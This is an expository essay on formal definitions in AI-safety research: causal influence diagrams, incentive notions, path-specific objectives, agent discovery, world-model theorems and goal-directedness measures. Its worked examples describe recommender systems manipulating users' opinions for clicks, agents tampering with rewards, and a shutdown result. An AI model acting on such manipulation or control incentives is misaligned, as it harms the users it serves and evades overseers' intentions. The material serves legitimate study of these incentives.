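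In *Slopocalypse*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complains that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, which is only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited the gap between the two. His tone is hostile, and OpenAI's release did settle questions that mathematicians had cared about for decades. But his point about proxies is close to Wentworth's, and it applies more strongly to alignment. The famous open problems in mathematics use definitions that had already proved useful, whereas it is still unclear whether a new definition of "agent" or "abstraction" is any good, and a hundred theorems about it may not settle that.

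Wentworth had already distinguished a definition's rigour from its fit to the concept in 2021, in a discussion of his post. A definition can have either without the other. He thought that infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus, were at first less ad hoc than the limits that replaced them, although they had no rigorous foundation until the 1960s. When proofs are easy to produce, rigorous definitions become common, but someone still has to check whether they fit their concepts.

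Computer-checked proofs do not close this gap either. Proof checkers such as Lean confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to confirm that it means the same as the English one. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz remarked of an earlier batch of results that having Lean proofs does not guarantee that they prove the results named in their titles. People also have to compare the checked proof with the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. Checking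 is harder for a question such as whether a system deceives its users, which, unlike the Navier–Stokes problem, has no precise statement that everyone accepts. A proof checker cannot compare a formula with a vague idea.

Some kinds of theorem are valuable even when they are easy to produce. One is a proof that a set of requirements has exactly one solution, which answers the first question above. Another is a counterexample, such as a rival formula that meets every requirement but gives absurd answers. Researchers could ask a model to look for one before publishing a definition, and Shimi might have found the fault in his measure this way. A surprising theorem about a definition already in use can also show people that they have been reasoning badly.

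The usual way to tell whether a definition could show its user to be wrong is to check whether it commits them to specific conclusions. The engineers in Wentworth's story believed that their system was secure, but anyone who uses mutual information must conclude that it was not and that it should be redesigned. A definition of manipulation that can always be stretched to fit what its user already thought about a product cannot show that user to be wrong.

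When people formalise a word, its vagueness tends to move somewhere else, and it helps to find out where. Krueger and colleagues' definition of a revealed incentive refers to a learner with enough capacity and experience, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. In a causal graph, the vagueness moves to the choice of variables. Even mutual information, which does so well on the other questions, needs a probability distribution that the formula does not provide. Take the message system with Y = X² again, but suppose that the sender never sends 0, so that X is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then Y is always 1, the enemy learns nothing, and the mutual information falls from 0.918 bits to 0. Two engineers who disagree about which messages people will send can therefore disagree about whether the system leaks. But they can now see the source of their disagreement and check the message logs.

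## Incentive, defined with causal influence diagrams

An influence diagram originally showed a decision, what the decision-maker wants to maximise (the utility), and the other facts that matter. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, and the sprinkler affects the grass. When he decides, Mr Jones knows the forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. In 1966 Ronald Howard showed how to value information by comparing the best expected result with it and without it. By this measure, the forecast is worth something to Mr Jones, but knowing whether the newspaper has arrived isn't. Analysts used such results mainly to delete useless observations from a diagram, so that a computer could find the best decision faster.

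In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues used the diagrams to predict decisions rather than to help make them. A trained machine learning system also makes decisions that score well on some objective. If it is good at this, it will tend to use the information an ideal decision-maker would use, and to influence the things an ideal decision-maker would gain by influencing. An outsider can then predict the system's behaviour without examining its internals. The designers are well placed to draw the diagram, since they chose the objective and the inputs.

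### The diagram and the model behind it

The nodes of a causal influence diagram are decisions, utilities and ordinary variables. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Every other arrow represents a causal relationship, which Howard's diagrams did not require.

A structural causal influence model adds numbers to the diagram. It is a structural causal model built on the diagram, in which each variable takes finitely many values, the utilities are real numbers, and the decision has no function yet. A policy supplies that function by assigning a decision, possibly with some randomness, to each thing the agent might observe. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility. Once a policy is in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model and we can intervene on it in the usual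 way.

### Four notions in place of one

People had used the word "incentive" for at least four relations between an agent and a variable X. The 2021 paper defines each relation and gives a test for it that uses only the diagram.

Some of the tests require deleting useless observations first. An observation is useless, or "nonrequisite", if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect. Removing the arrows from these observations to the decision gives the diagram's minimal reduction.

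| Notion | Question about X | The diagram allows it exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it knew X before deciding? | X would not be a useless observation |
| Response incentive | Must a good decision change when X changes? | a directed path leads from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set X as it liked? | a directed path leads from X to a utility in the minimal reduction |
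| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect the agent's utility by way of X? | a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility |

An agent can benefit from knowing something without benefiting from controlling it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The program would benefit from knowing whether the person's gym clothes are dirty, since dirty clothes are a sign of exercise, but it would gain nothing from making them dirty.

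### Predicting grades

Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades and does not want it to treat people differently by race or gender. In the diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The model is given the applicant's high school and gender but not their race, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

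In an example with invented numbers, there are two schools, A and B, and two racial groups of equal size. 80% of students in one group attend A, and 80% of students in the other group attend B. Students from A get a high grade with probability 3/4 and students from B with probability 1/4. The model scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

The best policy is to predict a high grade for students from A and a low one for students from B, which is right 75% of the time. A variable has value of information if

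best expected utility when the agent sees X > best expected utility when it does not.

Without the school, the model could be right only half the time, so the school has a value of information of 0.25. Gender has no value of information, and neither does race, because race adds no information about the grade when the school is already an input.

The model has an incentive to discriminate by race, in the sense that race has a response incentive. A variable X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision for some setting of the noise variables. Here the noise settings stand for individual students. Some students would have attended the other school if they had been of the other race, and the model would then have predicted a different grade. This holds under the only optimal policy, so race meets the definition. Gender does not, because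 the arrow from gender to the prediction disappears in the minimal reduction.

Under a standard definition from Matt Kusner and colleagues, a decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. Kusner's graphical test showed only where unfairness was possible, and it flagged both race and gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, a condition that flags only race.

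They suggest hiding the high school from the model. This removes the response incentive on race, but with our numbers it also reduces accuracy to 50%. Race now has value of information, because a model that learned a student's race would be right 65% of the time (0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4). If the designers later add an input that happens to correlate with race, the problem comes back. When the school is visible, the model must respond to race but would gain nothing by learning it, so "the model has an incentive to use race" could mean either that it has a response incentive or that race has value of information.

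When there is no response incentive, the theorem guarantees that some optimal policy is fair, but not that every optimal policy is. Once the school is hidden, every guess is right half the time, so a model that predicts high grades for men and low grades for women is optimal, though plainly unfair.

### Recommending posts

In the recommender example, users' original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system uses to choose posts. The original opinions and the posts both affect the users' influenced opinions. The posts and the influenced opinions together determine clicks, which are the system's utility.

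Koen Holtman, who designs safety mechanisms for AI agents, suggested some click rates in a discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. The system picks five posts to suggest one after another, and a user who does not click leaves the site. Users click on a post about cats with probability 0.5 and on one about pandas with probability 0.4. But anyone who clicks on a panda post is converted and clicks on every later one.

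Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2. The optimal policy is to show pandas and change people's opinions.

A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing, along with its policy, a new rule for how X depends on its causes. The users' original opinions have a lot of it, because if everybody had loved pandas before they arrived, the system would get all five clicks every time. But the system cannot change the opinions people held before they saw any posts, so the value of controlling them is little help in predicting what it will do.

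An instrumental control incentive takes the system's abilities into account. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

U(X_d) is the utility when X takes the value it would have if the agent had chosen d, while everything else follows the agent's real decision. Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one of which acts only through X. If changing that copy would change the utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

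We keep the five panda posts but give users the opinions they would have had after seeing cats. Nobody converts, so the posts get 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.66 clicks instead of 2. Because the number of clicks changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' *original* opinions. Panda posts then score 0.66 and cat posts 0.97, so the system shows cats, and the company loses more than half of its real clicks. In the new diagram, posts still affect users' opinions, but no arrow leads from influenced opinions to the reward, so there is no longer a path from the decision through opinion to utility. A path through predicted clicks remains, which is why the system still recommends posts that people like.

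The remedy depends on a predictor that leaves out the effect of earlier posts. One could train it on how users respond to each post offered by itself. Holtman thinks this would work but would leave much less usable data. He adds that real recommenders group users by their past clicks, which reflect opinions that earlier recommendations may have changed.

### What the diagram can guarantee

All four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if no model with a given diagram has an incentive that the test rules out, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. It is complete if every incentive it does not rule out is present in at least one model with that diagram. No sound test that uses only the diagram can therefore rule out more incentives than these do.

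The completeness proof for instrumental control incentives uses a path from the decision through X to a utility. Every variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1, so the optimal policy chooses 1 and gets 1. If X had behaved as though the decision were 0, the utility would have been 0.

Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues found two faults. The proof showed that an observation could be statistically related to the utility, which does not mean that seeing it lets the agent do any better. The criterion itself, taken literally, also implies that a student's high school is no use for predicting their grade, an error that could be found because the definition was precise.

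Soundness is much more useful to a designer than completeness. A missing path rules out the incentive, provided the diagram is right, but a path that is present shows only that the diagram "admits" the incentive, and the model that proves this may look nothing like the real system. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their tests could overestimate incentives for this reason. They thought they could probably adapt Christopher Meek's 1995 result, that almost all probability distributions show a dependence wherever the graph permits one, to incentives. That would help less than it seems to, because the tests do not measure strength, and an incentive worth one click in a million still counts as an incentive by these definitions.

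### How the definitions changed

The 2019 paper defined two incentives: an agent had an "observation incentive" for anything with value of information and an "intervention incentive" for anything with value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that these definitions count things an agent cannot do. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. A pilot whose altitude sensors were broken beyond repair would still have an observation incentive for altitude. Neither fact helps predict what the program or the pilot will do, so the 2020 paper introduced "response incentives" and "control incentives", which require a causal connection to the decision. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts but called the older two "value of information" and "value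 of control", as decision analysts do, and renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives".

The change affects the analysis of a proposal for safer question-answering systems. Suppose we ask such a system whether a company will go bankrupt and reward it for being right. If investors trust the system, predicting bankruptcy may cause bankruptcy, so it could gain by making its answers come true. Armstrong proposed flipping a coin. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets its reward once the truth is known. Under the 2019 definition, the system still has an intervention incentive on the state of the world when the coin lands tails, although it cannot influence anything. Under the later definition, it has no instrumental control incentive in either case, which is surely the result we want.

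This history gives only limited support to the idea that the formalism could correct its users. If the 2019 definition had been informal, most readers would have silently added "if the agent can do anything about it", and nobody would have noticed the problem. A formula leaves no room for that. But the problem was already known when the formula was written. The 2019 paper avoided the term "control incentive" on the grounds that it should apply only to things an agent can influence. The paper also had a reason to keep the broader notion, which is that diagrams leave things out. Players have made *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code by pressing the right buttons, and an agent might likewise discover an influence that nobody drew. The 2020 change was mainly a judgement, based on intuition, about what the word "incentive" should be used for, and the formula's exactness made the definition easy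 to correct.

The mathematics constrains its users more in the case of fairness, where the choice of incentive affects which predictors count as discriminatory. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues proposed testing for discrimination by checking whether a system benefits from inferring a sensitive attribute. The grade predictor passes this test, since race has no value of information once the school is known. Carey and colleagues considered a combined standard, under which a system is discriminatory only if it also has a response incentive, and a car accident predictor with a similar structure passed. The 2021 paper relies on response incentives instead and recommends redesigning the grade predictor.

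The earlier standard, value of information, distinguishes some cases that response incentives do not. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men because women had applied to more competitive departments. The 2019 paper describes two hypothetical universities that both select students by the department they chose, one to fill each department with the right number of students and the other to covertly keep women out. Gender affects admission through the choice of department at both universities, so response incentives do not distinguish them. Value of information does, because only the university that wants to keep women out would gain from learning an applicant's gender. The formalism does not settle which standard of fairness to adopt. But people who say that a system has "no incentive to discriminate" now have to choose one, and by that standard a system they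 thought was unfair may have no such incentive.

### Side effects and path-specific objectives

The 2020 paper presented the recommender remedy with a warning that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Armstrong and Gorman develop this problem with a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players, with the aim of getting them to buy expensive items. One item, the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom, is no better than an ordinary longsword but much flashier and more expensive. A new player who loses to somebody carrying it may blame the sword for the loss and buy one.

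The designers could reward the game for the purchases players would make if their ranking of the items had not changed. This works if the ranking is the only thing the flashy opponent affects. But players also learn about the game by losing a match, and this can increase purchases too. If the matches that teach players the most also distort the ranking, the game will still be rewarded for choosing those matches, and will distort the ranking as a result.

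Several of the researchers behind the diagrams accepted the point, which is why they added the word "instrumental". An agent with no instrumental control incentive on a variable may still change it as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than "side effect" suggests, because when two variables are correlated, the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the protected one. Holtman gave a simpler case. If every post the recommender can choose from changes people's opinions, their opinions will change whatever its objective.

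The redesigned diagram still has an arrow from posts to opinions, so the recommender can change opinions even though it has no incentive to. An engineer who checks the diagram can avoid assuming that the missing incentive means opinions will be left alone. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the notion of an impact incentive to cover such cases. It includes an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's utility or is a side effect.

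*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) generalises the recommender remedy. Designers first pick out the "delicate state", the parts of the world that the agent should have no incentive to control. They then train the agent to maximise only the effects of its actions on reward that do not pass through the delicate state. The recommender, for example, is credited only with the clicks that posts earn directly, and not with those that come from changed opinions. The paper shows that the same principle underlies earlier proposals to stop agents from tampering with their rewards, and work on the drift in users' interests that Krueger and colleagues studied. The method removes the incentive to control the delicate state, but the agent may still change that state as a side effect.

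### Someone has to draw the diagram

None of these results helps an engineer who has the wrong diagram, and it can be hard to tell that a diagram is wrong. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare pairs of diagrams that fit the same probabilities under every policy but give different incentives.

Suppose that political posts always leave users with strong opinions, that other posts always leave them with mild ones, and that users click exactly when the post is political. Strong opinions might cause the clicks, in which case the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Or political posts might have catchier headlines and opinions might have no effect on clicks, in which case it has no such incentive. A company that varied its posts at random would see the same data in both cases, however long it did so. Such experiments can show that posts change opinions, but not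 whether changed opinions cause clicks. To find that out, someone has to change opinions by another route, or find users whose opinions stayed mild after they saw political posts.

Diagrams also have trouble with causal connections that hold only some of the time. If we draw Armstrong's coin-flipping system as a single diagram, it needs an arrow from the answer to the world, for when people read the answer, and one from the world to the reward, for when they don't. Together these make a path from the decision through the world to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive. The system has no such incentive, because the two arrows never operate at the same time. The 2019 paper avoids this mistake by drawing a separate diagram for each side of the coin, but the person modelling the system has to know to do this.

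### Optimal policies and single decisions

The theorems describe agents that make a single decision optimally, though an engineer can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The 2019 paper defends optimality as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. This assumption is reasonable for finding out what a system is under pressure to do, but it does not show whether a particular system acts optimally. For example, Krueger's learners never learned to guess high through gradient descent, even where guessing high would have improved their long-run scores.

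The analysis can fail for systems with several interacting parts. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high scores and the critic towards scores that predict the real reward. Taken alone, the actor has the critic's score for the action as its utility, and no path leads from the action through the state of the world to that score. By the single-decision test, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the world. But the critic has learned which actions lead to reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world.

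There are two simple ways to apply the single-decision results to larger problems, and both have drawbacks. The first is to hold all the other decisions fixed, but other agents may adapt. For instance, an opponent who knows that you have better information may play more cautiously, and you can end up worse off for having it. The second is to combine all of an agent's decisions into one policy, but then you can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to, and this method does not work for several agents.

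For a single agent that makes several decisions and remembers enough of what it has seen, the same group has a complete test for value of information. Carey extends part of this to agents that forget, but there is still no complete test for them. He also uses the diagrams to study shutdown, and proves that an AI system will not harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

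Carey's thesis includes no experiments on AI systems, and the 2019, 2020 and 2021 papers rely on hypothetical examples. None of them shows that a recommender trained on predicted clicks would manipulate people less than one trained on real clicks. The diagrams give a reason to expect this if their arrows represent the causal relationships correctly.

### Which objective, and which definition?

Two of the five questions to ask of a definition are awkward for instrumental control incentives: where the vagueness went, and whether a rival definition would work as well.

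Much of the vagueness in "incentive" remains in the choice of utility node. The myopic recommender's training adjusts it only for the current click. If we draw the utility as that click, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the opinions a post produces, because they form too late to affect it, but if we draw the utility as all the clicks over a month, the recommender does have one. These choices are close to Krueger and colleagues' two readings of "incentive". The diagram makes the choice explicit, but an engineer has to understand the training to choose correctly. Under population-based training, the current click is no longer a good description of what the training selects for, so an engineer who copied the utility node from the scoring rule would get the wrong answer.

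Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer a rival definition, based on whether the agent would have acted differently if its decision had no effect on X. Everitt and colleagues note that this leads to the same test on the diagram. But the two definitions can disagree about a particular model. Suppose a recommender can show gripping posts, which get 10 clicks from a rested user, or calm posts, which get 5. Gripping posts tire users, and tired users click 20% less. The recommender shows gripping posts and gets 8 clicks. It would have got 10 if users had stayed as rested as calm posts would have left them. Because the numbers differ, it has an instrumental control incentive on tiredness, even though tiring its users reduces its clicks. It has no incentive under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because it would have shown gripping posts even if its choice had no effect on tiredness.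 Most people would also say that this recommender has no incentive to tire anyone.

The difference could mislead a designer who tries to remove every instrumental control incentive on users' wellbeing. Suppose instead that tired people click 60% less. Gripping posts now get only 4 clicks and calm ones get 5, so the recommender shows calm posts and its users stay rested. It has a useful instrumental control incentive on tiredness. If the designer removes this incentive by rewarding the clicks a rested user would have made, gripping posts score 10 and calm ones still score 5, so the recommender starts showing gripping posts and tiring its users.

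## Agent, defined by how a system responds to intervention

An influence diagram can show an agent's incentives only after someone has marked a node as a decision. Whoever draws it must already know which parts of the system are agents, and the mathematics won't reveal a mistake. In 2019 Paul Christiano privately raised this problem for actor-critic systems. A diagram that treats only the actor or only the critic as an agent hides the system's incentive to influence the world.

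*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports Christiano's objection and tries to replace the modeller's judgement with an experiment. Building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons", it proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent by this definition because it sets a price that it expects to be profitable, and would set another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it reduces the flow as well as anything could, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

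An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if assuming it has an objective makes its behaviour easier to compress. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition is based only on the system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

### Mechanism variables

To test the new definition, we have to change how a variable depends on others, not just its value. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. A causal graph that includes these mechanism variables is called a mechanised causal graph.

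Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise (X). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds it. The mechanism of X is the number p, the mechanism of U is the number q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing. If it goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Changing p and q changes the best choice:

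| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so suppose it plays many rounds and learns from them. An intervention on the mechanism of U moves the cheese to the same new place in every round, and the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning. An ordinary intervention sets the cheese's location in only one round, after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't adapt.

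### Running the discovery algorithm

The algorithm takes the results of such interventions and works out which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

1. For each pair of variables, mechanisms included, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Check whether each arrow between mechanisms is "terminal". An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds after W has lost its effects on everything downstream, but stops responding once V has lost its own effects.
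3. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Changing q changes the mouse's rule, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. This arrow passes the first half of the check because nothing is downstream of U. It also passes the second half, because the mouse has no reason to respond to q if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. Changing p also changes the rule, which gives a second arrow. That arrow is not terminal, because the mouse stops caring about the ice if its position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm therefore labels D a decision and U a utility. On this reading, the mouse wants to be in a particular square only because of the cheese.

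Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism, which real mice may not do. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. This comes close to assuming the answer, because it means that only agents show the behavior the algorithm uses to identify them. The theorem shows that the procedure is consistent, but it gives little independent support for the definition.

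The algorithm can also fail when its assumptions do not hold. If a human and a robot share one utility, as in an assistance game, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

### Thermostats, insects and frozen networks

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The thermostat together with its design process does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

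They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A trained network with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it will usually behave the same way even if its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because retraining in the altered environment would produce a different policy. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

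The same reasoning covers an organism that can no longer adapt. Suppose a species of insect evolved to fly towards light because light led out of its burrow, and people then put lamps inside the burrows. An insect that keeps flying into the lamps is not an agent in this respect, but its lineage may be one, since selection could favour insects that ignore light over many generations. Evolution fits the definition of a mechanism intervention quite well, because the change applies in every generation and we look at the behaviour that eventually results.

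A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify. If a user types that the "save" and "delete" buttons have swapped places, a capable model will press the other button, much as a person would. We can say either that the model adapted its policy or that its policy is a fixed function from text to actions and only the text changed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any policy counts as adaptive or fixed depending on which changes in behaviour we decide to count.

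A failure to adapt can be ambiguous too. A person who has not heard about a change will also carry on as before, but is still an agent. The definition depends on what a system would do if it were suitably informed, and it can be unclear what it would mean to inform a system that does not understand language.

### A remedy that looked safe

The definition exposed an error in the earlier work on incentives. The influence diagram made it look safe to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, because no path leads from changed opinions to that reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this is safe depends on how the company obtained the prediction model. If it fitted the model to past clicks, as companies commonly do, then the way users' opinions respond to posts affects the predictions, which in turn affect the recommender's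 policy.

The cat and panda posts from the earlier example illustrate this. Pandas get fewer first clicks but convert anyone who does click. Suppose the company's records come from users who saw up to five posts of one kind. Of those who saw pandas, 60% left after one post without clicking and 40% clicked on all five, an average of 2 clicks per 2.6 posts shown, or about 77%. The rate for cats is 50%. A model fitted to these averages predicts more clicks for pandas, so a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks will show pandas and convert people. If panda posts did not convert anyone, their rate would be 40% and the recommender would show cats. Its policy therefore responds to how posts change opinions, even though the influence diagram contains no path representing that effect.

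The remedy was probably designed for a different kind of prediction model, but the influence diagram looks the same for both. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an incentive analysis based on a diagram only when no variable other than a decision has a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms. Tom Everitt, a co-author of both papers, was in effect correcting his own earlier conclusion. The algorithm finds two agents in the actor-critic system, so the single-agent definition of an incentive does not apply.

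### What an agent that adapts must know

If a system adapts well to every change in its surroundings, its behaviour must contain a lot of information about them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for agents that make a single decision. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. One can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility from its optimal decisions under every change of a certain broad kind, except in some cases with finely tuned probabilities.

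The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an inspector has to guess whether a sealed box contains a faulty part, and 20% of boxes do, although we don't know this. We tell the inspector that we have put faulty parts into a random share r of the boxes. The share of faulty boxes is now r + (1 − r) × 0.2, which passes one half at r = 0.375. If we see a perfect inspector switch from guessing "sound" to guessing "faulty" at that point, we can solve for the original 20% without opening a box.

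Real agents make mistakes, so suppose the inspector scores 1 for a correct guess and their expected score is never more than 0.02 below the best possible. They may then switch when anywhere from 49% to 51% of the boxes are faulty, so from a switch at r = 0.375 we can infer only that the original share was between 18.4% and 21.6%. In the general theorem, the error also grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small.

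The theorem shows that an agent's decisions reveal causal relations among variables the agent never observes, even though the agent needs only the expected utility of each option to decide. It assumes that the decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine the utility. This assumption holds for a classifier but not for the mouse, whose choice matters because it changes where the mouse ends up. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

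Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the world. Their agent sees the whole state of an environment with finitely many states, where it can eventually get from any state to any other and the probabilities stay fixed. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. One can then compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

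|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. For example, the agent might have to try an unreliable door 100 times and, with its first move, commit to either at most 30 successes or more than 30. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where the agent's choice changes, which will be close to 100 times the probability that the door opens.

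For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. The bound is nearly the same for an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible but on goals of 1,001 steps, so even unreliable success at long tasks requires accurate information. For rare events, the bound is much weaker relative to the event's probability. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.015, larger than P itself.

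Richens and colleagues also prove that no method can derive a useful bound on these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step. They tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

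The theorem shows that the information is present in the policy, but the paper says explicitly that it does not show the agent uses that information to plan. It is easy to read more than this into the title. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. The title will not surprise readers who already use the term that loosely, but the error bound is still informative.

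By comparison, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 looks more like a relabeling. People often cite it as proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and a policy that always takes the same action meets that condition.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses one of the main limitations of these theorems, which is that they assume the agent fully observes its environment.

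### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues find the discovery algorithm's yes-or-no answer partly arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

The alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), needs no mechanism variables. It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For each level of success at the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. They then choose the level that best predicts what the system really does. For a single decision with k options,

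MEG = average of [ log(probability that this model gives to the actual choice) − log(1/k) ].

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also assigns that move a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. One that moves *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change MEG, so it avoids the fault Wentworth found in Shimi's measure.

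MEG and the discovery algorithm give different results for thermostats. If the goal is a comfortable room, a thermostat that always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets the same maximum MEG score as the perfect mouse. Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent, because it would not adapt to a rewired heater. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the circumstances that actually occur, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions may solve this.

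"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When MEG was measured against whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like it was pursuing a narrower goal.

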